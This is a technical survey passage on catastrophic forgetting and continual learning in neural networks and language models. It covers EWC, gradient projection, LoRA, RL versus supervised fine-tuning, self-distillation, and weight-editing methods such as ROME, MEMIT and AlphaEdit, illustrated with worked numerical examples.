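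van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of calculating the Fisher values on small photographs of ten kinds of object, learned in pairs. Accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation, and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. An even cruder version, which adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring them, reached 83.4%. van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, but its lead over the shortcuts is less than twice the standard error of the difference. The choice of λ is a bigger practical concern, because the crude version needed a value orders of magnitude higher on the digit pairs. Developers who copy λ from someone else's paper may therefore get almost no protection. Exact values from only 500 examples gave 84.6% and took about two-thirds of the training time, so there is little reason to use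 the shortcuts.

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reports the strongest recent result for this kind of penalty. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of all the output scores when calculating each weight's importance. In the two-class example, this raises the squared gradient for the correct class from 0.0001 to 0.98. The importance now stays large when the model is confident, but it is no longer Fisher information, so the Bayesian derivation doesn't justify it. They tested the method on photographs of 100 classes, without storing images from earlier tasks or telling the network which task an image belonged to. When the network learned 50 classes first and the rest in five groups of ten, final accuracy rose from 11.4% with ordinary EWC to 66.2%. The first 50 classes make up only half of the test, so the network must also have recognised many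 images from the later classes.

This shows that a penalty can work on the hardest kind of test, at least after a large first task. When Liu and Chang divided the 100 classes into 20 equal tasks, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 17.2%. Some of the improvement may also reflect a weak baseline, because they built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library whose version of EWC uses the crude calculation.

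In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) sought a better measure of each weight's importance. Their method traces the score of the model's chosen token backwards through the network, assigns each weight a share of it, and makes smaller updates to weights with a large share for old tasks. They found that two copies of a Llama model, one fine-tuned to write summaries and the other to complete code, relied on largely different weights. When one model learned both tasks in sequence, the important weights overlapped more. They see this as a cause of forgetting, but some extra overlap is likely whenever both measurements come from the same set of weights. They report less forgetting than with earlier methods, both for full fine-tuning and for adapters.

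### Moving only in harmless directions

In the two-weight model, any change along (1, −1) leaves the answer to A the same. Gradient projection uses this by removing from each training step the part that would change the old outputs.

At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step on B would normally move the weights by (1, 0). The part of that step along (1, −1) is (0.5, −0.5), so the weights move to (1.5, 0.5). Later steps continue along the path that the model took when it alternated between the tasks, because at that learning rate each step on A exactly cancelled the part of the step on B that had changed A's output. The weights converge to (3, −1).

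Orthogonal gradient descent, which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to whole networks. After each task, it stores the gradient of the network's output for a sample of old examples, and it makes every later step perpendicular to all the stored gradients. The protection is exact in the two-weight model, but in a deep network the gradients change as the weights move, so the stored ones gradually become outdated.

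Gradient episodic memory, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in the same paper as the accuracy matrix, stores old examples instead of gradients. At every step, it calculates the gradient of the loss on each old task and checks whether the planned step would raise any of these losses. If so, it replaces the step with the closest one that would not. Steps that improve old tasks are allowed, so learning a new task can also improve performance on old ones.

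This rule can miss a small amount of damage at the start. The two-weight model begins with no error on A, so the gradient of A's loss is zero and the rule allows the full first step, to (2, 1). After that, the rule keeps A's error from growing but doesn't reduce it. The weights end at (3, 0), where the answer to A is still wrong by 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the remaining error would be only 0.02.

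Both methods restrict the weights more with each task. Once the two-weight model has also learned B, any change to its weights would alter its answer to A or B, so under strict projection it could learn nothing from a third task.

### Reserving weights for each task

Freezing weights gives firmer protection than a penalty. PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik published in 2017, divides one network among several tasks:

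1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and train the others a little more to make up for the loss.
3. Freeze the weights that remain, and use the zeroed ones to learn the next task.
4. To perform an old task, switch off all the weights added after it.

The network's outputs on old tasks stay exactly the same. But someone has to tell the network which task it is performing, and old tasks can't benefit from later learning. If each task keeps half of the weights that are still free, about 3% of the network's weights are free after five tasks.

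Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add weights instead of dividing them up. *Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes how each new task gets a separate network, called a column, with connections from the earlier columns. The new column can use what the earlier ones have learned without changing their weights.

Language models rarely have such clear divisions between tasks, but freezing can still help. Hou and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues largely prevented spurious forgetting by freezing the model's bottom layers.

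Sparse memory fine-tuning, from *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) by Jessy Lin and colleagues, is a more precise way to choose the weights. It requires a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots. For each token, the model selects a few slots that match its current internal state and adds their contents to its calculation, so most of the table plays no part in any particular answer. When the model learns a new fact, the method counts how often the model uses each slot to process that fact and compares this with how often it uses the same slot for ordinary pre-training text. It then trains only the slots that are unusually active for the new fact. A slot that the model uses in almost every English sentence stays fixed, even if the model also uses it for the new fact.

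Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with a LoRA adapter and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, although all three methods taught the new facts equally well. This is strong evidence that choosing the right weights matters. However, they tested only two question-answering tasks, and a table of memory slots is better suited to storing facts than to learning a skill such as judging whether a product is defective. Developers also have to add memory layers to an ordinary transformer and train them before they can use the method.

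| Method | What it must store | When it runs out of room |
|---|---|---|
| EWC with a single penalty | An old value and an importance value for every weight | Storage stays constant, but importance adds up until too few weights can move |
| Gradient episodic memory | Examples of every old task | The store fills up, or the old tasks rule out every useful step |
| Orthogonal gradient descent | Gradients, each as long as the full list of weights | Memory fills up quickly; in the end no perpendicular direction is left |
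| PackNet | A label showing which task each weight belongs to | No free weights remain |
| Progressive networks | A new column and its connections for every task | Never, but the network keeps growing and costs more to run |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Counts of how often ordinary text uses each slot | New facts need slots that old abilities also depend on |

### LoRA

The most widely used restriction was designed to save memory rather than prevent forgetting. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from work by Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft in 2021. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

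new matrix = W + B·A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only these 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W contains. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. In practice, a fixed factor also scales the product B·A. After training, developers can keep the adapter separate or add the scaled product to W, so the model runs as fast as before.

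LoRA limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not which directions. The product B·A can still alter every entry of W. In the two-weight model, an adapter limited to the direction (1, −1) would solve both tasks, but one limited to (1, 0) would ruin task A just as full training does. LoRA's training loss does not favour the harmless direction, so an adapter is not guaranteed to forget less than full training.

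Experiments have given conflicting results on whether LoRA reduces forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, with datasets ranging from about 100,000 questions and answers to about 20 billion tokens of text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA learned considerably less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's earlier ability on tests of common sense and school science. Full fine-tuning changed the weights in ways that would need a rank 10 to 100 times higher than adapters usually have, which helps explain why LoRA learned less.

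In the mathematics test by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and forgot more. Their model was much smaller than Biderman and colleagues' main model, which had seven billion weights, and they trained it on far less data. They used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for every method. Adapters usually work best at about ten times the rate used for full fine-tuning, so this choice probably put LoRA at a disadvantage. That may explain why LoRA learned so little, but not why it forgot more, since lower rates generally reduce forgetting. A lack of spare capacity doesn't obviously explain the extra forgetting either, because Marek and colleagues' model was pre-trained on about 150 tokens per weight, whereas Llama 2's smallest model was pre-trained on nearly 300.

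Biderman and colleagues' result is the better guide for large language models, because their models and data were much closer to those in commercial use. Lin and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion, though a 71% drop shows that LoRA gave little protection. Marek and colleagues' experiment is enough to refute the general claim that a method that learns less must also forget less. Developers who choose LoRA still need replay and tests on held-out tasks, and they should tune its learning rate separately.

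When a model is updated repeatedly, each new adapter can also interfere with the earlier ones. Hossen and colleagues list several methods, including O-LoRA and InfLoRA, that restrict each new adapter to directions with little effect on previous tasks. These methods combine LoRA with gradient projection. Hossen and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, keeps all the weights fixed and learns small changes to the model's internal states. Tasks that affect the model's outputs in similar ways share one set of changes, and each task also has a small private set in the deepest layers.

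After training a task that joins an existing group, CRAFT adds only part of the result to the shared set. The share is

h/(h + KL),

where h is a chosen constant and KL measures how far the new training moved the outputs from the group's earlier behaviour. If the divergence is three times h, only a quarter of the change goes in. Hossen and colleagues report better overall performance and less forgetting than strong LoRA-based methods, on the TRACE benchmark and a sequence of 15 tasks.

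They also prove a limit on how much performance on an old task can drop. The average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 nats allows a loss of at most 10 percentage points. But the divergence must be measured on the old task's inputs, and CRAFT's training penalty uses inputs from the new task. A small divergence on refund questions (the new task) therefore doesn't guarantee that answers about delivery times (the old task) stay the same.

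CRAFT is meant to identify the task from the model's internal states, so that the right changes can be loaded without a label. The refund company may not need this if customers open return claims through a form. Its software can load the adapter that judges defective products for those claims and run every other conversation on the original weights.

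## Training on the model's own outputs

Replay adds old material to the training, and methods such as EWC limit how the weights can change. Developers can also reduce forgetting by training the model on answers it writes itself. The refund company has thousands of past cases in which employees decided whether a product was defective or misused. It could use SFT to train the assistant to reproduce the employees' answers. Or it could have the assistant write its own answers and reinforce the ones that reach the right verdict. Researchers call this second method on-policy training, because the training text comes from the current model's policy.

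The two losses look similar. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, then

SFT loss = −average of ln π(y | x), over answers y that someone supplied;

RL loss = −average of A(x, y) · ln π(y | x), over answers y that the model wrote.

The advantage, A, measures how good an answer is compared with other answers to the same question. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and A is positive for answers that score above the group's average and negative for those below it. RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives at least occasionally, whereas SFT can pull the model toward any answer in the data, however unlikely the model was to give it.

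### A model that must say an even number

Suppose a model says "2" with probability 0.6, "4" with probability 0.3 and "3" with probability 0.1, and developers want it to say only even numbers. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 60 will be "2", 30 will be "4" and 10 will be "3". If the developers discard the wrong answers and fit the model to the other 90, it will say "2" two-thirds of the time and "4" one-third of the time. The KL divergence from the old policy is then

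D(new‖old) = ⅔ · ln(0.667/0.6) + ⅓ · ln(0.333/0.3) = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats.

Suppose they use SFT with a teacher who always answers "4". The model again gets every answer right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.204 nats. The extra change comes from the teacher's preference for "4", which the task doesn't require.

No policy that says only even numbers can have a divergence below 0.105. For any such policy,

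D(policy‖old) = D(policy‖reweighted policy) + 0.105,

and a KL divergence is never negative. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this for any task with right and wrong answers. They also prove that repeated reweighting leads to the closest correct policy the model can represent, under conditions that real networks need not meet. An ordinary gradient step only approximates the reweighting. In the example, it raises the output score of "2" twice as much as that of "4", so the ratio between them drifts above two to one. But this still favours an answer the model already preferred.

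Both figures above are D(new‖old), but the forgetting law described below uses D(old‖new), which is infinite for both new policies because neither ever outputs "3". A real network never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. If each new policy kept a probability of 0.01 for every answer it had dropped, D(old‖new) would be 0.14 nats for reweighting and 2.33 nats for imitating the teacher, so reweighting stays closer to the old policy in both directions.

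### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used the same prompts for SFT and for RL with GRPO. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no KL penalty. Because the learning rate and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

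With RL, the average score on six general benchmarks barely changed as the model improved at the new task. With SFT, the average fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a considerable drop. The same pattern appeared in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can in simulation and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

The researchers built a smaller test, called ParityMNIST, to find out what determines the amount of forgetting. A small network first learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on the digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. For SFT, the researchers picked one arbitrary way of labelling the digits correctly, while RL left the choice to the network. They measured forgetting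 as the loss of accuracy on the clothing pictures.

They then checked how well different measures of change predicted this loss. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for:

| What the researchers measured | R² |
|---|---|
| D(old‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(new‖old) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between probabilities) on the new task | 0.80 |
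| Change in weights, measured in three ways | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activity, measured in two ways | 0.52 to 0.55 |

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against D(old‖new), SFT and RL fell on the same curve. They call this an "empirical forgetting law", meaning that a model forgets more the further its policy moves on the new task, whatever the training method. The law is convenient because developers can measure this divergence without any old data. In the language models, however, R² was only 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues plausibly attribute the unexplained variance to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy, but it could also reflect real differences in how updates affect old abilities.

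ParityMNIST is simple enough that one can calculate which correct labelling diverges least from the original network. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the old ability than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old ability. So SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL if its training answers are close to what the model would already have said. Nobody can calculate the ideal answers for the refund assistant, because that would require listing every acceptable reply and its probability.

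### Learning from worked examples

RL needs a way to score answers, but many datasets contain only good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, offer a way to train on-policy from such examples, called self-distillation fine-tuning. It uses the fact that a language model often does a task better after reading an example in its prompt. Suppose a customer reports a cracked hinge on a pair of headphones, and the company has an employee's answer explaining why this is a defect. The method then works like this:

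1. The model, called the student, answers the customer without seeing the employee's answer.
2. Another version of the model, called the teacher, receives the customer's message together with the employee's answer as an example. Its prompt asks for a response of its own, which discourages copying. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.
3. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher calculates its probabilities for the next token. These differ from the student's wherever the example makes another continuation more likely.
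4. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities by changing the student's weights.
5. The updated student answers the next customer, and the process repeats. After training, the student no longer needs the examples.

The mathematical derivation uses D(student‖teacher), but the opposite direction worked better in practice.

The method needs a teacher that does the task well and stays close to the original model. On the tool-use task, a Qwen model with seven billion weights solved 42% of the problems without examples and all of them with examples. The teacher's divergence from the original model, D(new‖old), was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same examples.

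Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in sequence: tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With SFT, its performance on a skill dropped once training moved to the next. This is good evidence for the method, but three skills are too few to show what would happen over 50.

Self-distillation also taught the model new facts from previously unseen Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model then answered 89% of questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 98% and 80%. A model that received the right article with each question scored 91% on the first set and 100% on the indirect questions. For facts like these, a search that reliably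 finds the right article would therefore work at least as well as changing the weights.

Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as much training time, because the student has to generate new answers throughout training. Its success also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion did better by four and seven points. Students sometimes began their answers with "Based on the text…" when there was no text, a phrase copied from the teacher. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer in the loss mostly suppressed this. It was also difficult to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

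Some of the benefit could come from the teacher rather than from on-policy training, so Shenfeld and colleagues also trained models on a fixed set of the teacher's own answers. On the tool-use task, these models did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with self-distillation. The student benefits from corrections to the answers it writes itself, including its mistakes.

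### When the teacher has already read the solution

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and self-distillation can damage this ability. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a teacher that could read the full solution to each. They then tested the models on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each:

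| Reasoning model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

Training used answers of at most 4,096 tokens, whereas the tests allowed almost 39,000. When Kaur and colleagues capped test answers at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the models they examined did at least as well as before training, but they did worse when allowed longer answers.

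Short training answers were not the whole cause. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned on-policy from a larger teacher without access to the solutions, under the same length limit. When the teacher had access to them, accuracy fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues think the teacher discourages the student from checking its work. A reasoning model often writes "wait" or "but" before correcting a mistake. A teacher that is given the solution is already on the right path, so it gives these words a low probability. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the teacher gave a "but" a probability more than 300,000 times lower than the student did. After training with a larger teacher that was given the solutions, the smallest model wrote "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens,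 down from 3.85. With a teacher that was not given them, the rate was 3.79. These findings fit the explanation but don't establish that using these words less often caused the loss of accuracy.

The problem also depends on the task. In the tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation raised an Olmo reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. One of the two reasoning models that Kaur and colleagues trained on number puzzles also improved slightly. Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning or measure whether self-distillation preserves unrelated abilities in reasoning models. But their results show that on-policy training can damage an ability even in the subject it is meant to improve. If the refund assistant were a reasoning model, its developers should try showing the teacher only the employee's verdict and test the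 assistant with long answers as well as short ones.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that RL is naturally resistant to forgetting. (This is a different Luo from the 2023 fine-tuning study.) They first object that earlier tests were too easy. One influential study used datasets two to seven years older than the model, whose pre-training may have included similar material, making the tested abilities harder to lose.

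They therefore built the Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning benchmark (MRCL) from datasets released in 2025. Models that handle both images and text learn five tasks in sequence: interpreting medical images, finding the shortest path through a grid, solving mathematics problems with figures, solving visual puzzles and reading financial charts. The original model does poorly on most of these tasks and generally assigns lower probability to the correct answers than it does on the older benchmark.

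Here are the results for a Qwen model with four billion weights. GSPO is a more recent variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method, described below. The loss is the average drop on the first four tasks between the end of training on each and the end of the sequence:

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Final average accuracy | Loss on earlier tasks (points) | Navigation, just after learning → final |
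|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 | 72.8% → 5.7% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 | 46.1% → 15.3% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8.2 | 53.9% → 32.7% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 | 85.9% → 43.2% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 3.0 | 83.6% → 73.7% |

RL clearly caused forgetting in this test. After GRPO training, the model was worse at navigation than before it learned the task, when it scored 20.8%. Its average on 11 general-ability benchmarks also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT.

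SFT still forgot about twice as much as GRPO, so the results also support the claim that RL forgets less. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the researchers trained the SFT models on final answers without worked reasoning. These models learned to answer directly, while the RL models reasoned before answering, which may explain some of the difference.

### Measuring divergence on the old tasks

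Luo and colleagues also object to measuring divergence on the new task. As the two-weight model shows, that divergence can be the same whether or not the model forgets the old task. If the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared change in the output. Learning task B moves that task's output from 1 to 3, so the divergence on task B is 2 nats both for the weights (3, 1), which ruin task A, and for (3, −1), which preserve it. On task A, the divergence is 2 nats for (3, 1) and 0 for (3, −1).

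Divergence on the old task does limit the damage, as in the bound that Hossen and colleagues proved for CRAFT. Luo and colleagues prove a version for answers of many tokens. Suppose K is the average D(old‖new) per token, measured on old questions and along answers that the old model writes. H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Then

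change in average score ≤ B · √(H · K/2).

The product H · K is the divergence for a whole answer, so the bound gets weaker as answers get longer. With scores from 0 to 1 and the researchers' training limit of 2,048 tokens, a divergence of only 0.0001 nats per token allows a drop of 32 percentage points. At 0.001 nats per token, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible drop, so it rules out nothing. The bound is therefore better as an argument for where to measure than as a practical guarantee for long answers.

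The usual KL penalty in GRPO is the average of D(new‖old) on the new task. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, it reduced the drop in performance on earlier tasks from 13.6 to 8.2 points in a model with four billion weights and from 14.5 to 8.1 points in one with two billion. They nevertheless conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only makes learning harder. The smaller model did learn much less with the penalty, and its final average was two points lower than without it.

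### Continual Policy Optimization

Developers often can't keep old data, so Luo and colleagues designed Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) to limit divergence on old tasks without it. Like EWC, it makes important weights harder to change, but it avoids the extra gradient calculations that Fisher information requires. It assumes that the weights that moved most while the model learned a task are the ones that matter most for it:

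1. Train the model on the first task with ordinary RL.
2. In each weight matrix or other block of weights, find the weights that moved most, and add them to a protected set. The researchers used the top 2.5% in the two larger models and the top 10% in the smallest.
3. Train on the next task with a penalty on changes to the protected weights:

   total loss = RL loss + λ × average of |θᵢ − θ*ᵢ| over the protected weights,

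   where θᵢ is the current weight and θ*ᵢ its value at the end of the previous task.
4. Add the weights that moved most during this task to the protected set, and continue.

Models trained with CPO and GSPO learned the new tasks about equally well, but the two larger models forgot far less with CPO. With four billion weights, performance on earlier tasks dropped by 17.7 points under GSPO and 3.0 under CPO. The drops were 17.3 and 2.2 points with eight billion weights, and 18.5 and 14.4 with two billion. The four-billion-weight model's average on the 11 other benchmarks also rose from 59.5% to 64.3%, although its accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

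The choice of weights matters. When Luo and colleagues protected randomly chosen weights in the four-billion-weight model, its final accuracy was 56.2%, almost the same as with GSPO alone. The form of the penalty also matters. Penalising absolute changes gave 67.3%, but penalising squared changes to the same weights, as EWC does, gave only 57.4%. Luo and colleagues explain that the squared penalty allows many small changes, which add up. That may be right, but the approximation they derive from the KL divergence also penalises squared changes, so their derivation doesn't account for most of CPO's success.

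CPO can also run out of unprotected weights. If each task adds a different 2.5% of the weights to the protected set, all of them will be in it after 40 tasks, though the experiments stopped after five. CPO only penalises changes to protected weights, so they could still change, but learning would probably become harder.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Song Lai and colleagues, who also reported in 2025 that RL forgets less than SFT, offered a different explanation from the one in *RL's Razor*. As Shenfeld and colleagues describe it, they gave the credit to learning from wrong answers. RL makes these less likely, whereas SFT usually sees only correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

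| Method | Who writes the answers? | Does it learn from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model | Yes | Low |
| RL that uses only correct answers | The model | No | Low |
| SFT | Someone else | No | High |
| SimPO | Someone else | Yes | High |

Wrong answers are therefore not necessary for low forgetting. However, the wrong answers used in SimPO came from another model, so the test doesn't rule out an additional benefit when a model learns from its own mistakes.

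According to Luo and colleagues, Howard Chen and colleagues (2025) also emphasised on-policy data and gave the KL penalty only a small role. This is compatible with *RL's Razor*. Although Luo and colleagues write that the paper partly credits the KL penalty, its RL experiments had no such penalty, and the model still stayed close to its old policy.

Other researchers had suggested that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small number of changed weights to rounding. Their training software stored weights in a format with few digits, so many small changes were lost. When they used a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed, and the models performed the same.

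On-policy data is therefore the best-supported explanation for RL's advantage over SFT. The replay experiments by Shi and colleagues also support it, since replaying someone else's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as replaying the model's own. The oracle test narrows the explanation to how close the training answers are to the old policy. Sampling from the model is a practical way to get close answers.

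The forgetting law is useful only for comparing different ways of training the same model on the same task. MRCL doesn't refute it for that use, but the law doesn't show that an update with a small divergence is safe, or that models will keep their abilities through a series of updates. *RL's Razor* tested mostly long-established abilities after a single update, whereas the MRCL models had to keep skills they had learned at most 2,400 training steps earlier. Such recent skills may be easier to lose, but neither study tested this directly.

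If the refund company has two new versions of its assistant that judge defects equally well, their divergence from the old model on defect cases gives an easy first indication of which one forgot less. If the company also has past questions about deliveries and book returns, it can measure the divergence on those too, where forgetting would matter. It should then check the answers, because a large divergence may only mean that the assistant now words the same correct answer differently.

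## Editing facts and skills directly in the weights

Training changes a model's weights through many small steps. Model editing instead calculates a change to chosen weights directly, usually to replace a single fact. This could let maintainers correct a model quickly without changing anything else. How well it works depends on how separately the model stores its facts.

### How ROME replaces a fact

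Most later methods build on ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". The search had three stages:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal state for every token at every layer.
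2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so that it tends to lose the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring one saved state at a time, and see which states bring the answer back.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feedforward blocks contributed up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the full name. Edits also worked best in the middle layers, which supports this conclusion. Later users often skip the search for the best layer. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applied ROME to moral judgements using the default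 layer of a software library.

A feedforward block has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the current state into a list of numbers, k. The second, W, turns k into the block's output, v = Wk. ROME treats k as a key and v as the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it does the following:

1. It averages the keys that the model produces for the last token of "Space Needle" in about 50 random contexts. The result is k*.
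2. It searches for an output v* that makes "Paris" the likely answer. A KL penalty on the prompt "Space Needle is a" discourages other changes to what the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It changes W so that k* retrieves v*:

   W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions those keys use most. Of all the weight changes that make k* retrieve exactly v*, this update changes the outputs for ordinary keys least on average. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one form to work out which layer someone has edited.

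For example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself. Suppose we use ROME to make the key (1, 0) retrieve (1, 1) instead. The gap v* − Wk* is (0, 1), and the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited one, so its output stays the same. The key (0.8, 0.6) has an overlap of 0.8, so its output moves by 0.8 times the gap. The output for another Seattle landmark could therefore also move toward Paris if its key is much like the Space Needle's.

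Meng and colleagues tested for this kind of damage with CounterFact, a set of false facts to write into a model. They made one edit at a time in GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the question. When they asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also taught the new facts, but the model then preferred the correct answer for neighbouring subjects only 40.4% of the time.

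### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME was a research tool for changing one fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. MEMIT calculates the changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers. In tests reported in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT took about nine hours to edit 10,000 facts across six layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

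Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, those of V₁ the values they should retrieve, and those of K₀ a sample of keys whose outputs should stay the same. For a single layer, the change is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁) K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

This minimises the total squared error on old and new keys, so the new facts may be stored only partially. In the example, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity matrix, the key (1, 0) would retrieve (1, 0.5), halfway to its target.

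Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this compromise with the idea behind gradient projection. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, looked for directions that these keys hardly use, and allowed changes only there. If P is the matrix that projects onto those directions and PK₀ = 0, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

and the outputs for all the protected keys stay exactly the same.

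Suppose the key (0.8, 0.6) in the example needs protection. Projecting ROME's change away from it restores its old output, but the edited key (1, 0) now retrieves only (1, 0.36). *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how an edit gets weaker when its key overlaps with protected ones. The projection also affects the unprotected key (0, 1), which ROME had left alone and which now retrieves (0, 0.52). AlphaEdit can strengthen the edit by making a larger change in the allowed directions, but this also shifts the outputs of unprotected keys further.

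The guarantee is also only approximate. The sample has far more keys than a key has dimensions, so generally no direction is unused by all the keys. AlphaEdit therefore accepts any direction whose use by the keys falls below a small threshold. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much the outputs for protected keys changed in Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. The changes grew as edits accumulated and often exceeded those caused by MEMIT.

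AlphaEdit still did much better in Fang and colleagues' tests. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. MEMIT reached 98.6% with GPT-J, however, so its poor result on Llama 3 is partly due to the model. AlphaEdit also preserved scores on six tests of general language ability through 3,000 edits. It was less successful at leaving neighbouring facts unchanged, and Llama 3's score on these fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Fang and colleagues edited in batches of 100, so the 2,000 facts required only 20 rounds of changes to the weights.

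### Collapse under repeated edits

Real corrections tend to arrive one after another. In early 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* showed that models edited repeatedly with ROME and MEMIT gradually lost facts and general abilities, then broke down.

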